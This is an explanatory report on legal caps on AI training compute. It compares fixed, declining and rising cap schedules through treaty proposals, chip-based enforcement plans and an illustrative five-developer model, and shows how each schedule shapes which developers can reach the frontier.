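# Fixed, declining and rising caps on AI training compute, and who can reach the frontier

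## What a training-compute cap limits

A training-compute cap is a legal ban on training any AI model with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. Researchers have proposed such caps, mostly as part of international agreements, to stop developers from building AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. A cap is simple to write into law, but the same cap allows better models every year, because developers keep finding ways to train a better model with the same number of operations. A government must therefore decide whether to keep the cap fixed, lower it or raise it, and that choice affects which developers can build the best models the law allows.

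### Training runs and FLOP

A large AI model consists of numerical values, called parameters, arranged in a structure called an architecture. During a training run, computers feed the model data and adjust the parameters step by step so that its predictions improve. The first stage, pre-training, uses a very large and varied dataset. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by fine-tuning it on examples of a particular task or rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

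A run's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that AI chips use. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at its rated 312 trillion FLOP/s for a week, executes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that speed a single chip would need about a century to reach 10^24 FLOP, so developers run thousands of chips side by side.

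Sources disagree about which compute should count towards the total. Heim and Koessler would count pre-training alone, since fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to it. Their figure dates from 2024, before developers put much more of their compute into post-training. The EU's AI Act counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The difference matters more for a ban than for a reporting rule. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can match the gain from a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and a cap that ignored post-training would still allow developers to make those improvements.

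### Why compute roughly predicts capability

Regulators would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they can test that only once the model exists. A developer can calculate a training run's FLOP before it starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure. Compute is a useful substitute for capability because of scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and loss, the error in a model's predictions. As developers increase compute, along with the number of parameters and the amount of data, loss falls along a fairly smooth curve.

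Practical abilities improve less smoothly with compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. Either way, training compute is a reasonable guide to a model's general ability but a poor guide to whether it has a particular dangerous skill.

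The relationship also holds only for a given algorithm and quality of data. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) stresses this when explaining the cap in its draft treaty, which aims to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The team argues that scaling laws cannot forecast what a given number of FLOP will produce across the field while algorithms and data are both improving quickly. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligent system would take, and MIRI describes its cap of 10^24 FLOP as a gamble that this is too little to build one.

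### Caps, reporting thresholds and current models

Existing laws set reporting thresholds rather than caps. A developer may cross the threshold but takes on duties by doing so. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the rule as in force. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for fine-tuning, as a reader pointed out in the discussion of MIRI's reasoning. A 2023 US executive order also set a reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order on returning to office.

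Heim and Koessler defend thresholds of this kind as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. They advise against using compute alone to decide which safety measures a developer must take, because it is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. A cap relies on the same proxy far more heavily, because it prohibits any harmless model it catches, while a filter only makes the developer spend some time on paperwork and tests.

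Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for controlling AI development internationally, four of which set a numerical compute threshold for a ban. The ban would begin at 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's treaty, at 10^25 in a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and at 10^27 in separate proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre. Most of these plans would also supervise training runs below the ban. Both 10^27 proposals would require a licence from 10^25, and MIRI would monitor runs from 10^22.

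The table lists these numbers alongside figures for well-known models. Unless otherwise noted, the model figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks trends in AI.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Model or rule | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 | GPT-3 (2020) | Model |
| 10^24 | MIRI's draft treaty | Proposed cap |
| about 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 | Model, figure from MIRI |
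| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Reporting threshold |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Proposed cap |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4 | Model |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1-405B | Model |
| 10^26 | California SB 53 | Reporting threshold |
| 4.6 × 10^26 | Grok-3 | Model |
| about 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 | Model, largest known run |
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Proposed caps |

The proposed caps span a factor of a thousand, and their effects would differ greatly. MIRI estimates that a training run at its proposed limit would cost around a million dollars, and some models that anyone can already download used more compute than the limit allows. A cap of 10^25 would have forbidden GPT-4, and by about mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level. Far fewer had reached 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok-3,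 released in February 2025, as the first, and projected around 30 by the start of 2027.

A cap of 10^27 FLOP exceeds every run in the table, though perhaps not every run that exists. Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026, but it also found that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace the largest run doubles about every five months and would have passed 10^27 well before now. The public evidence for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a chip count: Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the model the company's first run on more than 100,000 AI chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. That count cannot be converted to a FLOP total without the length of the run and the speed the chips achieved.

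The machines for such a run exist. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that one site could complete that many runs in a month. Twenty runs of GPT-4's size take about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the same site could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in about ten weeks, or more than 400 runs a month at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A cap restricts the size of each run, so a developer with a large data centre may still train as many permitted models as it likes unless another rule prevents it.

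A cap on training doesn't restrict inference, the computing that a finished model does when it answers a request. *Beyond Training* points out that none of today's thresholds covers inference. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying under a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute at inference. Developers would have the same four options under a ban, and a stronger motive to use them.

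### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given amount of training compute yields. It rises when researchers find better training methods or architectures, or ways for a model to learn more from the same data. Effective compute expresses these gains on the FLOP scale:

effective compute = training FLOP × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

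Suppose a cap of 10^25 FLOP takes effect this year and efficiency then triples annually, a rate that MIRI quotes from earlier research and considers too low for recent years. A training run at the cap would have an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 9 × 10^25 FLOP after two. A developer could then legally build a model that would have required nine times the cap when the law began. To keep effective compute at its original level after two years, the government would have to lower the cap to a ninth of its starting value, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

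Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than raw FLOP, but much harder to measure. An inspector can count operations, but measuring how much more efficient new methods are requires comparing them with old ones on a chosen test, and different tests can give different answers.

People often describe both cheaper hardware and better algorithms as "AI getting cheaper", but the two have different effects under a cap. If a new chip delivers twice as many FLOP per dollar, a training run at the cap costs half as much, so more developers can afford the best permitted model. The run still contains the same number of operations and, with the same algorithm and data, produces an equally capable model. Better algorithms make the best permitted model more capable and also reduce the cost of matching any older model.

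Epoch AI found that training compute had grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more and partly because hardware improved. Once a developer reaches a cap, it can no longer make a training run larger by spending more, but it can still pay for researchers, better data and experiments that raise efficiency.

### Two meanings of reaching the frontier

Under a cap, "reaching the frontier" can mean training a model at the legal limit with the best available methods (the capped frontier), or matching the best model that anyone holds. The frontier in the second sense includes pre-cap models, which developers trained before the cap began and may keep using. A ban on new training runs does not remove these models, which would take a further rule ordering their owners to delete or shelve them.

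The gap between the two frontiers depends first on the level of the cap. Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would permit. A newcomer that trained a model at that cap on the day the treaty took effect would reach the capped frontier at once but remain far behind the owners of the largest existing models. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would be twice the compute used for Grok 4. Unless a developer had secretly exceeded that level, no existing model would have used more compute than the law allowed, and the two frontiers would start close together. How the gap then changes depends on the cap's schedule.

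The size of the gap between newcomers and the owners of existing models can be deliberate. MIRI's team distinguishes a cap meant to prevent superintelligence from one meant to prevent any advance on existing models, which someone worried about job losses might want. The team wants the first kind, but it recommends staying below today's frontier as a precaution because it cannot tell how far above that frontier the danger begins. The second kind works only while nobody can train a model better than the pre-cap ones, so it creates a lasting gap between newcomers and existing owners.

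Developers can also build new models from pre-cap ones by fine-tuning them, reusing their components or expanding them, so those with the strongest old models have the best starting point. If the law adds the original run's FLOP to the new model's total, an owner cannot retrain a model that is already over the limit, but if it counts each run separately, the owner can keep improving that model with a series of small runs. MIRI's treaty addresses this with a separate limit on post-training, which Koopmanschap and Barten report as 10^23 FLOP.

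The largest training run does not necessarily produce the best model, even among models of the same age. Successive GPT models up to GPT-4 each used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and had been concentrating on post-training. A developer that can afford a run at the cap also needs methods and data as good as its rivals' to reach the capped frontier.

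### Three ways to set the number over time

Heim and Koessler find that it is not obvious whether reporting thresholds should rise or fall over time. Rising efficiency is a reason to lower them, while evidence that models of a given size pose little risk is a reason to raise them. A cap can also be fixed, lowered or raised, and the claims made about who gains from each design need testing against the evidence. A fixed cap keeps the same FLOP number as algorithms improve, and supporters claim it spreads access to the frontier as more developers become able to train at the limit. A declining cap lowers the number to offset gains in efficiency, and critics claim it freezes the set of developers who hold frontier models. A rising cap lifts the number on a published schedule, and critics usually complain that it favours early movers, who can prepare for each increase before anyone else can afford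 it.

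## How fixed, declining and rising caps change who can reach the frontier

A cap affects developers differently because some can afford larger training runs than others. A limit of 10^26 FLOP restricts a company that could pay for a run of 10^27 FLOP, but not one that can pay for only 10^25. Whether the smaller company catches up depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper, how quickly algorithms improve and how the cap changes.

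### How access spreads without a cap

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat AI training as two conversions. Money buys operations, at a rate that depends on hardware, and operations yield performance, at a rate that depends on algorithms. In the longer 2023 version of the paper, Pilz and colleagues write this as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

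where i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts money into FLOP, f_a converts FLOP into performance, and p is performance on a direct measure such as error on test data. Both functions improve over time, so the same spending produces a better model each year.

This improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to achieve, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. The idea comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which described the same two effects for methods that let developers learn more from the same data.

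Pilz and colleagues follow three groups through several rounds of improvement: large investors trying to advance the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with very little compute. Suppose a model gains some new ability, "Capability X", once its performance passes a certain level. The large investors reach that level first. After another round of improvement, the middle group can train a model with Capability X, and eventually individuals can too. But by then the large investors have used the same improvements to build a better model.

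Leaders stay ahead in this model because all developers are on the same curve, on which higher spending gives better performance at every date. Tucker and colleagues make the equivalent point about data, that a gain in efficiency leaves developers' ranking unchanged if they all use the same algorithms and keep their other assets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies the argument to companies with a tenth of the frontier's compute, and concludes that a trick that helps them and the leaders equally leaves the gap at tenfold.

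The result assumes that each group's spending stays constant, that all groups benefit equally from new methods, and that each can use only models it has trained itself. In practice, large investors have raised their spending faster than others and kept some of their methods secret, which widens their lead. But some have also sold access to their models or published the parameters, which gives smaller groups capabilities they could not afford to create.

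Leaders can also lose their advantage if performance has a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and a bigger budget now barely improves their accuracy. Once leaders reach such a ceiling, the performance effect fades for them, but the access effect continues for everyone else, who then catch up.

Diminishing returns can work in a similar way. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a scaling law in which loss equals 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7, where C is effective compute and 1.7 is the loss that no amount of compute removes. A hundredfold advantage in effective compute roughly halves the removable part of the loss. As algorithms and hardware improve, that part shrinks for everyone, and so does the difference between leader and follower. The paper finds that the difference eventually shrinks even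 if the leader's spending grows about 3.6-fold a year while the follower never spends more than $1,000.

How reassuring this is for a follower depends on what people want from the model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap always closes eventually on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without one, such as the length of task a model can complete, the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. In the paper's example, a software engineer who needs reliable code for tasks of a fixed length will eventually find a cheap model good enough, but one who wants to hand over ever longer tasks will keep noticing the difference.

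### Adding a cap

The model of Pilz and colleagues contains no legal limit on training. The extension that follows, including all its numbers, is an original illustration of how the schedules work and should not be read as a forecast. With a cap, the best new model that developer i can train at time t has an effective compute of

E_i(t) × min(b_i(t), C(t))

where E_i is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the cap began, b_i is the largest run the developer can afford and C is the cap, both in FLOP. The function "min" takes the smaller of the two. A developer that can afford more than the cap trains at the cap, and any other developer trains the largest run it can pay for.

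A fixed cap removes part of the performance effect for the largest developers, because their best models can then improve only through better algorithms. A developer below the cap also benefits from cheaper hardware, so it gains on the leaders until it reaches the cap.

Suppose that five developers can afford runs of 10^27, 3 × 10^26, 10^26, 3 × 10^25 and 10^25 FLOP when the cap begins. Their spending stays flat, but cheaper hardware raises the compute they can afford 1.4-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year for all of them. These rates are close to the 1.4 and 2.8 that Gundlach and colleagues use. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024) projects that the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run will fall from $155 million in 2024 to $30 million in 2029, which fits the hardware rate.

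The comparison also includes a model that Developer 1 trained with 10^27 FLOP before the cap began and is allowed to keep using. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime that would also allow this. For simplicity, the example assumes that the old model never improves.

All three caps start at 10^26 FLOP. The fixed cap stays there, while each year the declining cap falls smoothly to a third of its previous level and the rising cap smoothly quadruples. The first table gives the periods in which each developer can afford a run at the cap.

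| Developer | Affordable run at the start (FLOP) | Fixed cap | Declining cap | Rising cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^27 | from the start | from the start | until year 2.2 |
| 2 | 3 × 10^26 | from the start | from the start | until year 1.0 |
| 3 | 10^26 | from the start | from the start | at the first moment only |
| 4 | 3 × 10^25 | from year 3.6 | from year 0.8 | never |
| 5 | 10^25 | from year 6.8 | from year 1.6 | never |

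The second table compares each developer's best new model with the pre-cap model. Each figure is the new model's effective compute divided by the pre-cap model's, so a value of 1 means the developer has caught up.

| Developer | At the start | Year 3, fixed cap | Year 3, declining cap | Year 3, rising cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 74 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 22 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
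| 4 | 0.03 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.1 | 0.74 |

Under the fixed cap, the top three developers' first new models have a tenth of the old model's effective compute. Algorithms improve efficiency about threefold a year, so these developers match the old model in about 2.1 years (3^2.1 ≈ 10). Developer 4 matches it after 2.4 years and Developer 5 after 3.2, well before either can afford a run at the cap. They can do this because better algorithms and hardware together make a fixed level of capability 4.2 times easier to match each year, while only better hardware makes a fixed number of FLOP easier to reach.

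The five developers become equal soonest under the declining cap. Each year the limit falls and the smaller developers' budgets go further, so after 1.6 years all five can train at the limit. The falling cap exactly cancels each gain in efficiency, so the best models they are allowed to train stay at a tenth of the old model's effective compute. If Capability X requires more than that, only the owner of the old model will ever have it under this schedule.

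Under the rising cap, Developer 3 can afford a run at the cap when the law begins but falls behind immediately, because the cap grows faster than the amount of compute it can afford. Developer 2 falls behind after about a year. After 2.2 years the cap exceeds what Developer 1 can afford, so it no longer restricts anyone. Developer 1's advantage over Developer 5 grows from tenfold at the start to a hundredfold, the same as it would have been without the law.

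In absolute terms, a fixed cap does not help small developers, nor does a rising one harm them. Developer 5 matches the old model after 3.2 years under both schedules, just as it would with no cap, because neither cap limits it during that time. Developer 3 does better under the rising cap, matching the old model after 1.6 years instead of 2.1. A cap cannot enlarge anyone's budget in this model, so it brings small developers closer to the frontier only by holding the large ones back.

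A fixed cap also shortens the interval between the first developer to reach a capability and the last. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call this interval the critical period and want governments to use it to prepare defences. If a capability requires twice the old model's effective compute, then with no cap Developer 1 reaches it after six months and Developer 5 after 3.7 years. Under the fixed cap, three developers reach it together after 2.7 years, and Developer 5 reaches it a year later. The cap gives the government more than two extra years before anyone has the capability, but much less time to study it while only a few companies have it.

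### What decides the outcome

The dates in the example depend on its numbers, but the formula gives two conditions that hold more generally. Let a be the yearly growth factor of algorithmic efficiency, h that of affordable compute and k that of the cap. In the example, a is 3 and h is 1.4, while k is 1 for the fixed cap, 1/3 for the declining cap and 4 for the rising cap.

A developer that starts below the cap will eventually reach it if h is greater than k, meaning that its affordable compute grows faster than the cap. The time this takes is

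ln(C ÷ b) ÷ ln(h ÷ k)

years, where C and b are the starting values of the cap and of the developer's affordable run. Developers training at the cap will eventually match a stronger pre-cap model if a × k is greater than 1, meaning that the cap does not fall fast enough to cancel the gains in efficiency. That takes

ln(P ÷ C) ÷ ln(a × k)

years, where P is the pre-cap model's training compute.

Lowering k lets more developers reach the capped frontier but delays the point at which that frontier catches up to the old model. Both conditions hold when k is between 1/a and h, which in the example means any cap that falls less than threefold a year or rises less than 1.4-fold. A fixed cap (k = 1) is well within that range. The usual claims about the three schedules are therefore claims about the value of k and, in one case, about the cap's starting level.

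For a fixed cap, the first condition requires only that affordable compute keeps growing. If hardware stopped getting cheaper and small developers could not raise more money, Developers 4 and 5 would never train at the limit. The second condition requires that algorithms keep improving, which other parts of the law may hinder. Barnett expects a lasting halt to require restrictions on research into more efficient training. If such restrictions cut the annual efficiency gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the top three developers in the example would need 5.7 years instead of 2.1 to match the old model.

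The cap itself might slow research, since researchers test new algorithms by running experiments on the same chips used for training. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how many past innovations developers could have produced under various limits, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress much. In the example, efficiency therefore grows at the same rate under all three schedules.

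### When a declining cap locks entrants out

Critics charge that a declining cap freezes the set of frontier developers. In the example, this is true of the overall frontier but not of the capped frontier, which all five developers reach within two years. The newcomers can't reach the overall frontier because the cap starts at a tenth of the old model's compute, and a schedule that exactly offsets efficiency gains preserves that initial gap.

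If the declining cap instead starts at 10^27 FLOP, level with the old model, and still falls threefold a year, Developer 1 can match the old model at once. Developer 2 can do so after 0.8 years, Developer 3 after 1.6, Developer 4 after 2.4 and Developer 5 after 3.2. Nobody can legally build anything better, so the four entrants catch up with the incumbent and stay level. Pilz and colleagues describe the same performance ceiling, except that theirs is not created by law.

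A declining cap locks entrants out of the overall frontier if it starts below the level of the best pre-cap model and falls at least as fast as efficiency rises. If it falls more slowly, the lockout is temporary. For example, if the cap halves each year while efficiency triples, the effective compute of the largest permitted training run grows 1.5-fold a year, which closes a tenfold gap in 5.7 years. If the cap instead falls to a quarter of its previous level each year, that effective compute shrinks by a quarter annually and the gap widens.

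A government that tried to lower the cap exactly as fast as efficiency grew could easily lower it too fast or too slowly, because Barnett reports estimates of efficiency growth ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and the cap fell only threefold, new models would overtake the old one in under two years.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that followers catch up on any measure with an upper limit, but their proof assumes that the follower's effective compute keeps growing, even if slowly. The result doesn't apply to this kind of lockout, because under an exactly offsetting cap the follower's effective compute stops growing once it reaches the cap. A new model with a tenth of the old one's effective compute can then be permanently worse, even on a simple test with a maximum score, unless both models already score close to that maximum.

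### When a rising cap favours early movers

The rising cap in the example favours the largest developer because it grows almost three times as fast each year as the compute the others can afford. If the cap rises more slowly, at 1.2-fold a year, access to the capped frontier widens. The top three developers keep up with the cap, Developer 4 joins them after 7.8 years and Developer 5 after about 15, compared with 3.6 and 6.8 years under the fixed cap. The top three also match the old model a little earlier, after 1.8 years.

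An intermediate case is a cap that rises exactly 1.4-fold a year, at the same pace as affordable compute. Developers 1, 2 and 3 would stay at the limit and Developers 4 and 5 would stay below it for as long as the schedule lasted. This schedule does freeze the set of developers at the capped frontier, the effect people usually complain about in declining caps.

A rising cap therefore favours developers that are already large if it grows faster than the compute others can afford. Budgets grow at different rates, so the cap can outpace some developers and not others. An entrant that attracts enough investment to expand its affordable compute more than fourfold a year will gain on even the fast-rising cap. If Developer 1, the leader, raised its spending 3.6-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for frontier companies, its affordable compute would grow about fivefold a year because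 hardware is also getting cheaper, and it would never fall behind the cap.

In that case, the fast-rising cap would still restrict Developer 1 after the other developers could no longer afford to reach it. By the third year, the largest run the cap allowed would be about 230 times as large as the largest Developer 5 could afford. The gap would be less than fourfold under a fixed cap and more than 4,500-fold with no cap. Whether a rising cap narrows or widens access therefore depends partly on whether the comparison is with a fixed cap or with no cap.

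### When developers do not share the same algorithms

All these results assume that efficiency improves equally for everyone. Suppose an entrant can afford any run the law allows, but its methods are always one year behind the leader's. Its efficiency is then a third of the leader's, so if both train at the cap, its best model has a third of the leader's effective compute. More money does not help, because the cap prevents the entrant from compensating with a larger run. This lasting threefold disadvantage could matter a great deal in fields such as financial trading, where Pilz and colleagues note that a model's value comes from beating a rival's.

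How this lag affects the entrant's absolute capability depends on the schedule. Under the fixed cap, the entrant passes the old model about a year after the leader does, at 3.1 years instead of 2.1. Under a declining cap that starts level with the old model, the entrant never reaches the old model's level. The government lowers the cap in line with the best methods available, so an entrant using last year's methods stays at a third of that level for as long as its lag persists. The earlier result that such a cap does not lock entrants out therefore holds only for entrants that can obtain current methods. An entrant whose methods improve more slowly than the leader's, rather than just later, falls further behind every year under any schedule.

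*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates that some developers of smaller models use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others, but attributes 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to training compute. A cap that holds several developers to the same number of FLOP removes compute, the larger source of difference between them, so they then differ in the quality of their methods and data, which a company can keep secret.

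A single efficiency figure may also not hold for runs of different sizes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, find that the largest past gains grew with compute, so developers with small runs benefited less. The declining cap in the example would shrink the permitted run from 10^26 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in three years. If new methods worked less well at the smaller size, a cap meant to hold capability constant would lower it, and newcomers would fall further behind the old model.

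Entrants can make up some of the difference by training on the outputs of a stronger model, often called distillation. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that this reduces the compute a developer needs by a factor of several, but probably less than ten. Under the declining cap that starts at 10^26 FLOP, distillation could therefore close part of the tenfold gap to the old model. It would also give that model's owner some influence over how far others could catch up, since the owner decides who may use the model and on what terms.

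## The case for a fixed cap

Under a fixed cap, a government sets one limit on training compute and never changes it. Everyone can see what the law forbids, companies get few occasions to lobby for a higher limit, and a handful of chip suppliers can do much of the checking. A fixed cap also keeps the largest developers at the limit while cheaper computing lets smaller ones reach it. But the best-known proposals that begin with a single limit let officials change it later, so some of the arguments for never changing it are stronger than the overall case.

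### Why leave the number alone

Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) makes the fullest argument for a hard limit. Aguirre, a physicist at the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, urges governments to prevent superintelligence and wants prohibitions to be as unambiguous as possible. Experts disagree about whether a given system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but they can count computing operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly argues that compute is an objective measure that lets governments intervene early. It rejects capability tests as the main trigger for intervention because no set of tests can cover every risk.

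In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on a different measure, a model's loss after pre-training. Better algorithms reduce loss, so such a limit would account for them automatically. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to do things like solve science problems and write code. A developer could therefore improve a model a great deal without changing its pre-training loss, whereas a FLOP total can include the compute used in both stages.

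Another argument for a fixed cap is that it gives companies fewer chances to lobby. Aguirre notes that companies often say they favour reasonable regulation but nearly always oppose any particular rule, as most of them did with SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. If officials review a cap every year, companies can argue for a higher number each time, whereas with a fixed cap they must win when legislators first write the law or persuade them to reopen it. Better algorithms weaken this protection, though, because they let companies train more capable models under the same cap without any change in the law. A company that wants more freedom therefore only has to stop legislators from lowering the cap.

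In *How to not build AGI*, the essay's chapter on policy, Aguirre proposes checking compliance through the few companies that make AI hardware. ASML alone builds the machines that etch the chips, TSMC manufactures most of them, and Nvidia, AMD, Google and a few others turn them into AI hardware. These suppliers could build controls into their products. A chip might stop after a set number of operations until a "governor", by default the company that sold it, renewed its permission. Each chip might also connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. The governor would receive reports of how much computing took place but would not see the model or its data.

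This plan needs China's cooperation, because Chinese companies are developing their own AI chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

Chip controls would work with a fixed, declining or rising cap, and the level of the cap matters more to inspectors than whether it changes. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sets out MIRI's draft treaty, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At that speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100s for 16 weeks, which few organisations could do in secret.

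### Aguirre's two limits

Aguirre proposes capping the compute that goes into any AI model's output at 10^27 FLOP and the speed of any AI system at 10^20 FLOP/s. He calculates that about 1,000 H100s deliver 10^18 FLOP/s, so the speed limit would allow one system to use roughly 100,000 of them. He wants a speed limit because very fast systems could be dangerous in their own right, and because a cap on training does not restrict inference. Developers would have to report models that reach 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s.

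In *Compute accounting technical details*, an appendix to the essay, Aguirre explains what counts toward the total. He starts from a single output and counts every earlier computation that could have changed it, including data preparation, training, fine-tuning and producing the output itself. If another AI model supplied some of the training data, he counts that model's training too, and so on for any models that supplied its data. The count stops only where a person has significantly changed the material.

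Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 10^25, for a total of 6.1 × 10^26. A second company then distils it, using 2 × 10^25 FLOP to generate examples with the large model and train a small one on them. Under Aguirre's rule, the small model's total is 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, although the second company used only about 3 per cent of that. The rule would therefore close two loopholes that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes, distillation and the reuse of old models.

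The same rule makes it harder for entrants to catch up. Distillation is one of their cheapest ways to approach a leader, but all of the leader's compute would count toward their own total. If the leader had exceeded 10^27 FLOP before the cap began, nobody could legally distil its model.

Large companies also benefit from an exception for discarded models. If a developer trains several models and people choose which to keep, Aguirre does not count the rest. A company that can afford ten runs at the limit can keep the best of ten models, while an entrant with money for one run has to accept the result.

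Counting the compute used to train a model's ancestors also introduces some of the ambiguity that Aguirre hopes to avoid. If an AI model helped to write the software for a training run, its output affected the result, so the compute used to train it arguably belongs in the total. If a programmer then revised the software, that compute might no longer count, but an official would have to decide how much revision was enough. Aguirre asks standards bodies to write a detailed technical definition, and a legal challenge to a 10^27 FLOP cap would probably concern that definition more than the number.

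He would introduce the limits in stages. The US government would first ask companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would cover every company that is based in the US, does business there or uses American-made chips. The government would also press other countries to do the same and warn that it might lift the pause if they refused. Within about a year, companies operating in the US would have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP, and chip makers would have to add the hardware controls. A cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would then need regular permission to keep operating.

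Next, the US, China and other countries that manufacture advanced chips would negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would use export controls to keep the best hardware from countries that stayed out. Finally, the agency would receive reports directly from chips, and the limits it agreed with its members would be legally binding in each member country.

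Aguirre describes both numbers as starting values, "adjustable as appropriate". The compute limit would stay fixed until the agency changed it. The agency could lower it to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could show that larger models were safe, which he suggests might take something close to mathematical proof. He cites a finding that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and concedes that if the most capable systems followed the same trend, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long".

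### Miotti's draft treaty

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, made an earlier proposal in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). It also starts with a single limit, 10^24 FLOP, and requires states to regulate systems from 10^21 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute a cap of 10^27 FLOP to Miotti, but that figure appears to come from a later plan.

As well as banning training above the limit, the treaty requires states to prohibit the deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above it, whether civilian or military. GPT-4, for example, would become illegal to keep. If states could enforce this, no pre-cap model would surpass the best new ones, and an entrant that reached the limit would match everyone else in compute. But enforcement would be very difficult. Barnett argues that a state may be unable to prove it has deleted every copy of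 a model, even when it has, because the files are so easy to copy.

Miotti's limit is also meant to change. The treaty's summary states that its thresholds will need to be lowered as algorithms improve. The article on revisions is less definite. It describes the thresholds as imperfect proxies, states that dangerous systems will take less compute over time, and requires member states to review the ban at least once a year. A future agency would adjust both thresholds and could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The cap is therefore expected to decline, but the treaty gives no formula, so each cut would depend on what governments could agree to that year.

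### What spreads under a fixed cap

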